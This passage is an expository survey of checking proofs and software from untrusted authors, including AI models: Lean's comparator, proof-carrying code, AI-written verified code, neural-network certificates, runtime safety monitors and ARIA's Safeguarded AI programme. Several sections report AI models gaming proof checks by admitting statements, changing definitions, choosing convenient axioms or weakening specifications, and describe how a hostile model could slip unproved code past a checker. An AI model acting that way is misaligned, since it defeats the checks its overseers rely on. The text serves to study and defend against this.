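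1. Write the statement yourself, in a file that imports only libraries you trust. Do this before you compile anything from the other party, because compiling a hostile file could alter your statement.
2. List the axioms you permit, normally Lean's three standard ones.
3. Turn on the second kernel, nanoda, which is off in the example configuration.
4. Run `comparator` from an account without administrator rights. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on your machine, and exports the results.
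5. `comparator` then confirms that the theorem and everything its statement refers to match your file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernels accept it. Reject the proof if any of these checks fails.
6. If the other party supplied any definitions, read them or have someone else examine them.

You still have to trust Lean's logic, `comparator`, the sandbox and at least one of the two kernels. The sandbox has had a known weakness, which the recommended command works around. If you misstated the theorem in the first step, the procedure will check a proof of the wrong statement.

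A Rocq user can follow the same order by hand, first writing the statement, then compiling the submission on an isolated machine, checking that it proves that statement, listing its assumptions and running `rocqchk`.

### Can a proof assistant withstand an adversary?

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams agreed that users had more important worries, but he expected that companies would start outsourcing proofs and that commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit weaknesses in the provers. He compared people who dismissed this risk to those who dismissed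 computer security in the 1970s and 1980s.

AI systems have since taken the place of Adams's contractors. In 2026 some specialists in formal verification argued that interactive theorem proving is "not adversarially robust", and that nobody should treat AI output as reliable just because it comes with a formal proof. They gave several reasons:

- A model may choose axioms that make the proof easier but defeat its purpose. With the axiom of choice, for example, it can prove that a solution exists without giving any way to compute it, which is no use to someone who wanted a program.
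- Many provers have official ways around their own checks. ACL2 lets users load arbitrary Lisp code if they take responsibility for it, and with such code one can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. A careful colleague would notice, but the critics assume that the colleague is an AI that cheats when cheating is rewarded. Lean's programmable syntax creates similar openings.
- Provers have soundness bugs. Agda's public list of proofs of `False` had 9 open and 74 closed entries.

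The critics knew of no case where an obscure proof of `False` had misled an AI's user, but they expected such cases to become more likely. Kumar's AI-assisted Collatz "disproof" is close to the kind of case they expected.

One reply conceded the point but argued that proof assistants are still much closer to robust than any other system that could judge an AI's work during training. It attributed Lean's weaknesses to its developers' priorities rather than a fundamental obstacle. The most obvious weakness was that a file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it. The critics agreed, and said they work on such systems themselves because they expect better specifications and hardened checkers to help. `comparator` supports the reply, since its sandbox and separate check address that weakness. The reply also claimed that Lean's kernel had no known holes, but that stopped being true in the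 summer of 2026.

Another participant suggested writing software directly in Lean, so that programs don't have to be translated from another language before anything is proved about them. This removes one source of error, but as a third participant pointed out, people may still ask for something other than what they want.

The tests by Baudart and colleagues support Paulson's observation. The model cheated by using admitted statements and changing definitions, not by exploiting kernel bugs. A program can detect both tricks, but it cannot check whether the original statement means what its author intended. The participant who defended Lean therefore writes the main statements with as little help from AI as possible. He expects to make mistakes but hopes they will be random, whereas a model that helped write the statement could introduce an error that makes its own task easier.

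## Accepting AI-written software only with a proof

Running a stranger's program poses much the same problem as accepting a stranger's proof. Reading all of it takes too long, and the author may be careless or hostile. A digital signature confirms who supplied the program, but reliable people also make mistakes. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that an operating system run a stranger's machine code if it came with a proof of its safety. They called this proof-carrying code.

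### Proof-carrying code on a small example

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the procedure. The computer that will run the program, called the host, publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and what the program may assume when it starts. The program's author compiles it and attaches a proof that it follows the policy. The host checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

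Suppose a host lets visiting programs read one array of `n` numbers, which starts at address `a`. Each number takes up four bytes, so number `k` is at address `a + 4*k`. The author's program returns number `i`, or 0 if there is no such number:

```
1        if i < 0 jump Out
2        if i >= n jump Out
3        r := Mem[a + 4*i]
4        return
5  Out:  r := 0
6        return
```

Only line 3 could break the policy. The host runs a program called a verification-condition generator, which scans the code and produces a formula that has to be true for the code to be safe. It works backwards from the end. The two `return` lines require nothing, because this policy sets no condition on the result. Line 3 requires `addr (a + 4*i)`, which means that the program may read that address. The program reaches line 3 only if neither jump happens, so the generator adds `0 <= i` and `i < n` as assumptions.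 In Rocq's notation, the whole formula is:

```
forall (addr : Z -> Prop) (a n i : Z),
  (forall k, 0 <= k < n -> addr (a + 4 * k)) ->
  0 <= i -> i < n -> addr (a + 4 * i)
```

The second line is the host's promise that every position in the array is readable. To prove the formula, the author applies the promise to `i`:

```
fun addr a n i promise low high => promise i (conj low high)
```

Here `conj` combines the two facts about `i` into `0 <= i < n`. Necula used a different formal language for proofs, but the host still checks a proof by checking its type.

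Suppose someone tampers with the program on its way to the host. If they delete line 2, the generator no longer produces the assumption `i < n`, so the old proof doesn't fit the new formula and the host rejects the program. If they change line 5 to `r := 7`, the formula stays the same and the host accepts the program, which is still safe but returns a wrong answer. Necula calls tampering "either detected or harmless", but this is true only of the kinds of harm that the policy describes.

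Loops make the author's job harder because the generator can't follow a loop through every possible number of rounds. The author has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of each round. If a proof is difficult, the author can make it easier by inserting run-time tests like lines 1 and 2.

Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in an existing system that interpreted each filter and checked every memory access at run time.

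### A checker with 2,668 trusted lines

The host has to trust its generator, its proof checker and the rules that proofs may use. Wu, Appel and Stump report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that these came to about 26,000 lines in Necula's system for Java programs. The generator took up 23,000 lines of C. Other researchers found that one of the typing rules was unsound.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, removed the generator and reasoned directly about machine code for the Sparc processor. Their theorem about a program is that it never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. The trusted base had these parts:

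| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Total | 2,668 |

About 70 per cent of the trusted lines are therefore the logic and the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, rather than program code. A second proof checker would not catch a mistake in these definitions.

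The checker also depends on a C compiler. Pollack thought a compiler fault was unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof. Appel and colleagues replied that an attacker can study the checker and its compiler, then design a proof to exploit a fault. Their checker uses no library functions and compiles to only about 3,900 instructions, so a determined person could read the machine code.

The drawback was that the proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the programs. Wu and colleagues reduced their size by letting the program's author first send a set of typing rules, each with a proof that it is sound. A small interpreter on the host then applies those rules to the program. This added 244 lines of trusted code.

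### Language models as the author

Programmers can now write such proofs next to the code they apply to. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for the compression format Zstandard, written in Lean. One line reads the first byte of a block, and a short proof beside it shows that the block isn't empty. Several language models produced harder proofs, about the decoder's tables, in about 20 minutes, though they first had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about. These proofs would once have taken a person far longer. The decoder was ten times slower than the standard tool.

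Benchmarks measure how often models can write code and prove it correct, usually from a finished specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and asked models for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 82 per cent in Dafny. The three sets contain different problems, so the percentages don't measure only the effect of the language. Dafny and Verus also rely on an SMT solver whose answers no small kernel rechecks, so accepting a proof in either means trusting more code than accepting one in Lean.

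*VeriContest* (2026) also tests whether models can write the specification. Its 946 problems come from programming-exercise websites, and each has a description in English, a specification reviewed by experts, a Rust program and a Verus proof. To grade a model's specification, the benchmark runs it on correct results, which it should accept, and on altered ones, which it should reject. The first version of `sorts` in the previous section would fail this test because it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of any list. In May 2026, two of the best models had these scores:

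| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.51% | 95.43% |
| Specification | 57.16% | 27.24% |
| Proof, given code and specification | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| All three for the same problem | 6.76% | 3.58% |

If success on each task were independent of success on the others, GPT-5.5 would complete all three on 7.7 per cent of the problems, close to its real score. Proofs are the main obstacle, but even with perfect proofs its score would rise only to about 56 per cent, because so many of its specifications are wrong.

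Grading a specification is difficult even with a reference. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) requires the model's specification to match a hidden one. *VERINA* (2025), another set of Lean tasks, first has language models try to prove that the two specifications agree, but the attempts are so often inconclusive that it falls back on tests. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), where models write their own specifications for 400 problems, a solution counts only if the specification covers every stated requirement and the verifier accepts the code.

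These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised results on VERINA from 15 to 55 per cent at small budgets by changing how models and the verifier interact. But most of these benchmarks consist of short exercises. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines in a collection of mostly small Dafny programs, and 117 lines in a set based on changes to real software.

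For whole repositories, *Vero* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every specification. An agent could otherwise raise its score by proving only the easy ones, and a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong. Theorem counts call for the same caution. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases, produced with almost no human work. That number doesn't measure how much of the code the theorems cover, though the project did find real bugs in a drone autopilot.

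### A blockchain verified with AI help

Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, is verifying parts of it in Rocq. Monad fixes the order of transactions before it executes them, so it may accept a payment from a sender whose money an earlier transaction is about to spend. If the sender then can't pay the transaction fee, the chain halts. The design therefore reserves part of each balance for fees, and the main theorem is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

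The team proved this by hand in July 2025, which took four person-weeks. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 adapted the model to let users change the size of the reserve and proved the theorem again almost automatically. When the team asked for a counterexample to their own written design for this feature, GPT-5.2 found one on its first attempt.

The theorem was about a mathematical model, and the C++ code differed from it. One computer on Monad's test network crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The code had read a provisional balance without recording that it relied on the exact amount, so it didn't detect that another transaction had changed the balance. Category Labs fixed the bug before the public launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

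For such proofs, the team uses BRiCk, a framework that represents C++ programs as data in Rocq, much as MetaRocq does with Gallina terms. Ordinary automation does most of the reasoning, and language models often supply the parts that need an idea, such as loop invariants. Users have to trust both the translation from C++ into Rocq and BRiCk's definition of what each C++ construct does.

In June 2026, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code to review, and it repeatedly missed the bug. It found the bug after it was given a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample. This is one bug, and the model found others without such help, but the result suggests that a precise specification can be useful before anyone has a proof.

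The verification is incomplete because the fee theorem assumes seven properties of Monad's core execution, and nobody has yet verified the other half of the fee check, which is written in Rust. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, has announced a similarly ambitious project with the makers of the messaging app Signal to verify the app's protocol and Rust code with the help of AI.

### lean-zip and the bugs around it

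Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the work as four steps with minimal human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, and then confirmed that it passed zlib's existing tests. Next it stated the main properties as theorems and proved them. The last step, writing a faster version and proving that it matches the first, was still in progress.

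The principal theorem, with shorter names, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Claude proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. The size limit comes from the proof, not the zlib format. The proof used a counter to bound the number of steps, and it worked with a limit of one gigabyte. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

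Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a proof of `False`, tested lean-zip in the spring of 2026 and published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the testing agent, also Claude, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see whether it crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found two bugs.

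The first allowed a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working. lean-zip's archive parser read the size of each compressed item from the ZIP file's header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The usual `unzip` program checks the size first.

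The second was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store an array of `n` bytes, the runtime needs 24 more bytes for its own records. Arithmetic on a 64-bit processor starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, so if `n` is 2⁶⁴ − 1, 24 + `n` comes out as 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read up to `n` bytes into them, which could overwrite other data in memory. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 had this fault and a fix was pending.

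The theorem is about two functions, `compress` and `decompress`, and neither bug is a counterexample to it. One bug was in the archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The other, the overflow, was in the Lean runtime, whereas the theorem concerns the functions as Lean's logic defines them. The argument for trusting a checked proof assumes that compilers, runtime systems and hardware work correctly, and here that assumption failed. Davis and Myreen avoided that assumption for Milawa by verifying its runtime as well.

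The theorem is also weaker than the claim that this zlib library is correct. It would hold even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while a decompressor often has to process damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. On both points, users depend on lean-zip's other theorems and on tests.

In all the test runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, although such errors have affected C versions of zlib for decades. This is partly due to Lean's design rather than the proofs, since the unverified archive parser had no memory errors of its own either.

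### Does the author's honesty still matter?

In the array example, the host wrote the policy and checked the proof, so the program follows the policy no matter who wrote the program or why. De Moura applies the same reasoning to AI. Someone who corrupts a model's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in everything the model writes and design them to escape the usual tests. De Moura concludes that a proof "cannot be gamed", because it covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

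This is right about the property proved, but a dishonest author can still exploit anything the specification leaves open. If the model also writes the specification, its honesty matters as much as before. Honesty isn't enough either, as GPT-5.5's specifications show. De Moura suggests a partial remedy in which the user and the model write a simple, slow program together, and the model then writes a fast one and proves that the two give the same results. The user has to understand only the simple program. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a theorem states the right thing, since models increasingly write the proofs.

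Most specifications of this kind relate a program's input to its output and don't cover its running time. *P³* (2026) found that agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA with programs whose running time grows exponentially. These programs have valid proofs but are useless on large inputs.

Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a function compares a guess with a password and must return `true` exactly when they match. It could stop at the first wrong character or always compare every character. Both versions meet the specification, but an attacker who times the first version can tell how many leading characters are right and guess the password one character at a time. To rule this out, the specification has to describe time as well as results. De Moura points out that this requires special languages for reasoning about timing and memory, because ordinary Lean definitions don't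 include either.

A program might also do more than its task. A theorem that a backup program stores every file correctly doesn't rule out that it sends copies to someone else. Appel and colleagues' policy instead lists what a program may do. Any machine instruction missing from their description of the Sparc is illegal, so an omission makes the host reject safe programs rather than accept dangerous ones. But a program that does nothing useful would satisfy that policy, so a buyer of AI-written software needs to specify both what the program must do and what it may do.

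Finally, the code that runs may not be the code in the theorem. Lean's `extern` feature makes a compiled program call outside code, such as C or assembly, in place of a Lean function. ImperialViolet used it to run fast assembly versions of some tiny functions, after proving that they matched the Lean originals, but couldn't extend the method to larger functions. Lean doesn't require such a proof, so a hostile author could prove a theorem about a harmless function and attach different code to it. Someone who accepts Lean programs from an untrusted model should check the theorem and also either forbid `extern` in the submitted code or demand a proof for each use.

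## Proof certificates for neural networks and the systems they control

People can read a program and write a specification for each of its functions. A neural network is a long list of numbers set by training, and nobody can point to the ones that make a vehicle brake or turn. But the network is still a mathematical function, so people can state and prove theorems about its outputs.

Each neuron in a simple network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of bad outputs, and searches the range for an input that gives a bad output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it reports that there is none, the user has to trust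 that the verifier is correct.

A neural network verifier's answer is weak evidence by itself. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, note that researchers have found errors in several verifiers and that rounding can make a verifier overlook a bad input. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it close to infeasible to verify Marabou, a mature verifier that runs on several platforms. Isac, Barrett and colleagues instead made Marabou write out a certificate, much as Rocq's `lia` does for a set of inequalities.

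### A certificate for two neurons

An example is the claim that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never outputs more than 1 for x between −1 and 2.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range for each neuron in turn. When x is between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −2 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. Therefore ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the first neuron gives 2 only when x is 2, and the second gives 0 only when x is at most 1.

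To get the exact bound, a verifier splits the range at the points where the neurons switch on, x = 0 and x = 1. Between these points, both neurons are linear. Write p and q for their outputs and y for f(x), so that p − q − y = 0. Now suppose that the claim is false and y > 1. In each case, adding a few equations gives an expression that should equal 0 but can't:

| Case | Equations to add | Sum | Why it can't be 0 |
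|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | p − q − y = 0 | p − q − y | p = 0, q ≥ 0 and y > 1, so it is below −1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | p − q − y = 0, x − p = 0 | x − q − y | x ≤ 1, q ≥ 0 and y > 1, so it is below 0 |
| x ≥ 1 | p − q − y = 0, x − p = 0, q − x + 1 = 0 | 1 − y | y > 1, so it is below 0 |

The certificate is a tree with two splits and three leaves, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers for the equations, all of them 0 or 1 here. The checker confirms that each split covers both sides of a ReLU in the network, adds up the equations and inserts the bounds. If the verifier had omitted the case x ≥ 1, the checker would detect that one side of a split was missing. If the verifier had left out x − p = 0 in the second case, the sum would be p − q − y. The bounds from interval arithmetic allow p to be as large as 2, so they don't rule out a sum of 0, and the checker would reject the leaf.

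Rocq can check the same argument:

```
From Stdlib Require Import Reals Lra.
Open Scope R_scope.

Definition relu (x : R) := Rmax 0 x.
Definition f (x : R) := relu x - relu (x - 1).

Theorem f_at_most_1 : forall x, f x <= 1.
Proof.
  intro x. unfold f, relu, Rmax.
  destruct (Rle_dec 0 x); destruct (Rle_dec 0 (x - 1)); lra.
Qed.
```

The two uses of `destruct` make the splits, and `lra` finds the multipliers. The splits also produce a fourth case, in which x is both negative and at least 1, and `lra` refutes that too. The theorem doesn't mention the range from −1 to 2 because only interval arithmetic needed it.

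### Marabou's proofs and their checkers

Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints at a leaf contradict each other. Marabou obtains them as a by-product of its search. To avoid too many splits, it also narrows each neuron's range. For example, if ReLU(b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. Adding equations can't justify this step, so the certificate records it as a lemma, and the checker accepts only lemmas that follow a rule from a fixed list.

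Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and was tested against four properties. For 113 of the 180 combinations, Marabou reported that no bad input existed. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed that all 77 were contradictory, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers had been right, but some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding. Producing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search.

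Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so its certificates don't cover that step. A mistake there could lead to a correct proof about the wrong query. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the verifier's features.

The first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with Imarabou, which calculates exactly and is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They proved that multipliers which pass Imarabou's test rule out a leaf, that each split covers both sides of a ReLU, and that all eight rules for lemmas are valid. They left for later the theorem that would combine these results to show that no bad input exists if Imarabou accepts a whole tree.

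The extra assurance makes checking much slower. On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds, the C++ checker about 0.05 and Imarabou about 106. Checking a proof is normally faster than finding it, but Imarabou took over a hundred times as long as Marabou's search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version should be possible.

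A single leaf is quick to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) requires the multipliers to be exact fractions, so, as with Rocq's `psatz`, rounding during the search can't lead to a false result. But the number of leaves can double with every ReLU, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even a small network may need a great deal of memory for its proof. If a method always gave short certificates, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open problem in complexity theory, so there may be no such method.

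Marabou records many lemmas that its proofs don't need, and verifiers can remove them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the contradiction at each leaf, finds the bounds it uses, traces them back to their lemmas, and deletes the other lemmas. The best version made the proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while the verifier ran 7 to 20 per cent longer.

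Networks with a few hundred neurons are still far smaller than a large language model, which may have hundreds of billions of weights. Verifiers that produce no certificates can handle some networks with millions of weights, but nobody seems to have produced a certificate of this kind for a network near the size of a language model. Language models also use activation functions that are not piecewise linear, whereas Marabou's proofs depend on splitting a neuron into linear cases.

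*BlockCert* (2025) offers a weaker kind of certificate for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It replaces one block of a transformer with an explicit substitute and records how closely the two agree on a given data set. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but the certificate covers only the inputs in that data set, while Marabou's covers every input in a range.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

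The theorem `f_at_most_1` is about real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded numbers. Single-precision arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits. For x = 16,777,218, the exact value of x − 1 is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. It then calculates f(x) as 2, although Rocq has proved that f(x) is at most 1 for every real x. In bfloat16, a shorter format that AI chips often use, the same error occurs at x = 258.

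For this tiny network, rounding doesn't affect the claim between −1 and 2. A large network adds up thousands of rounded products, and the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. Isac and colleagues cite work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard on exploiting rounding errors in networks that had passed verification. An exact checker like Imarabou doesn't prevent this, because the network still rounds even though the proof doesn't. One remedy is to prove a stricter bound than necessary. If rounding provably changes the output by at most 0.001, making the bound 0.001 stricter is enough.

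The network in the theorem may also differ from the one that runs, for instance if converting it between file formats changes an operation slightly. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces this risk by defining a network once in Lean and using the same definition to run, train and verify it. The proof still does not cover the fast numerical routines that do the arithmetic.

### A verified monitor for an unverified controller

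When a neural network controls a machine, each output affects the network's later inputs, so a bound on a single output doesn't establish that the machine will stay safe. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a network verifier to establish a property of the controller and a proof assistant to derive the safety of the whole system from that property. The proof assistant accepts the verifier's result without checking it, because importing certificates is still future work.

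It is often easier to leave the network unverified and check its commands as it runs. Suppose a learned controller drives a cart towards a wall. Every 0.1 seconds it proposes an acceleration, and a short program called a monitor either passes the command on or applies the brakes. The brakes reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, so a cart with speed v can stop within v²/10 metres. The monitor must keep the distance to the wall from falling below v²/10 metres.

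For example, if the cart is moving at 10 metres per second and the controller asks for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart would travel 1.01 metres in the next 0.1 seconds and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need up to 10.404 metres to stop, so the monitor passes the command on only if the wall is at least 11.414 metres away.

The proof that the cart never hits the wall is by induction on the number of steps. Assume that, at the start of a step, the cart has enough room to stop. If the monitor passes the command on, it has calculated that there will still be enough room at the next step. If it brakes, the distance to the wall shrinks by however far the cart travels, and the stopping distance shrinks by at least as much. Either way, the cart still has enough room.

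This theorem assumes nothing about the controller, so it holds even if the network was trained badly or was trained to crash the cart. Like a kernel, the monitor is a small trusted program that limits what a large untrusted one can do, but the monitor checks every command instead of a finished proof.

The theorem holds only if the brakes and sensors work as modelled and the wall stays where it is. On ice, the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, and a cart moving at 10 metres per second would need 25 metres to stop. The monitor would still let it accelerate with the wall 12 metres away. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann suggests that monitors should also compare sensor readings with the model's predictions. Such a monitor could detect weak brakes, though perhaps too late. The method also needs a safe fallback. A cart can stop, but an aircraft needs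 a backup controller that can fly it, and that controller needs its own proof.

The quantity that the monitor protects, the distance to the wall minus v²/10, is a barrier function. It starts at 0 or above, and no action the system is allowed to take can make it negative. Elementary physics is enough to find one for the cart, but writing one by hand for a power grid may be hopeless. Researchers therefore train a second network to act as the barrier function. Ammann calls such a network a neural certificate and hopes that it will leave the hard search to AI "while the checker stays small and trusted".

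Training only makes the barrier function work on the states tried during training. The safety argument needs it to work on every state, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* objects that the learned function is itself unverified. A network verifier has to prove that the function works on every state, which again limits the size of the network, though the barrier network may be much smaller than the system it protects.

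### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues extended this approach to AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. For the cart, this is the law of motion and the assumption about the brakes.
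- The safety specification states what must not happen, or how likely it may be. The cart must not reach the wall.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the cart, this is the proof by induction and the program that checks it.

A kernel can secure only the third component. It can confirm that safety follows from the world model, but not that real brakes are as strong as the model assumes, or that hitting the wall is the only danger. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

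### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on the guarantees.

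ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the programme's planned work on developing specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

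ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose owners use it. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model and run it without a gatekeeper, it makes more sense to strengthen the software that the model might attack. Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

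The programme is due to end in late 2027. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. The earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue until their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for further proposals had its first deadline on 31 October 2026.

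ARIA has therefore moved from guarantees about AI towards using AI to verify ordinary software. Kernels are better suited to this because a programming language can be defined exactly, unlike a supply chain, which can only be modelled approximately. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models on such tasks, since he considers a trusted kernel much harder to cheat than a set of tests. The soundness bugs of 2026 limit that advantage.

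### World models, harm and scale

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI system. An assistant with millions of users affects the world mainly through what they do with its answers, and no known equations predict that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among the approaches worth pursuing but says that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct".

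*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model doesn't have to be complete. It needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should be cautious, for example by assuming the weakest brakes the cart might have. This is a good answer for a cart, and perhaps for a power grid, but it doesn't help much with an assistant. A cautious model of what people might do with an assistant's answers would have to allow almost anything, so an assistant could be proved safe only if it never answered.

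AI systems might instead learn their world models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that can predict events and support formal proofs. It also cites methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from the real environment. But these measurements come from situations the system has already encountered, and the most serious accidents may happen in new ones.

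Harm is also hard to define. "The cart does not reach the wall" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "no one comes to harm". Ammann's plan includes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids the impossible requirement that nothing bad ever happens, but someone still has to define the harmful outcomes. People will also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the plan includes research on how those affected could decide.

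The objection about scale is the easiest to support with numbers, because certificates grow quickly for networks with a few hundred neurons. Proponents mostly avoid it by proposing to verify the monitor around a large network, or the code the network writes, rather than the network itself. Another proposal is to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates the limits of this translation with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises his mother the way he does. Much of what people value in current AI, such as understanding speech and pictures, is more like the second task.

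Ammann also leaves open how much the programme depends on AI agents being honest and reliable, which matters most if they help write the world model and the specification.

### Which properties have a certificate today

| Property | Checkable evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small ReLU network's output stays within a bound for every input in a range | Yes, a tree of cases with multipliers |
| Slight changes to one particular picture never change a small network's answer | Yes, by the same method |
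| A cart with a monitor never hits the wall, whatever its controller does | Yes, a proof about the monitor and the model of the cart |
| A program written by AI meets its specification | Yes, a proof term, if someone or some model can find the proof |
| A learned barrier function works in every state | Only if the networks involved are small enough for a verifier |
| A large language model never produces a particular sentence | No known method |
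| A large language model is honest, or never helps anyone to do harm | No, because nobody has stated the property exactly |

The second row covers only slight changes to one picture that a person has already labelled, because nobody has a formal definition of, say, every picture of a stop sign. A certificate for one picture doesn't cover the next one the camera takes.

The last two rows fail for different reasons. The claim about a particular sentence is precise, and prompts of limited length give finitely many cases, but far too many to try. A monitor could instead delete the sentence before it reaches the screen. This filter would be a few lines long and easy to prove correct, but the model could still express the same thing in other words. Blocking every sentence with that meaning would require a formal definition of the meaning, and honesty and harm lack formal definitions too.
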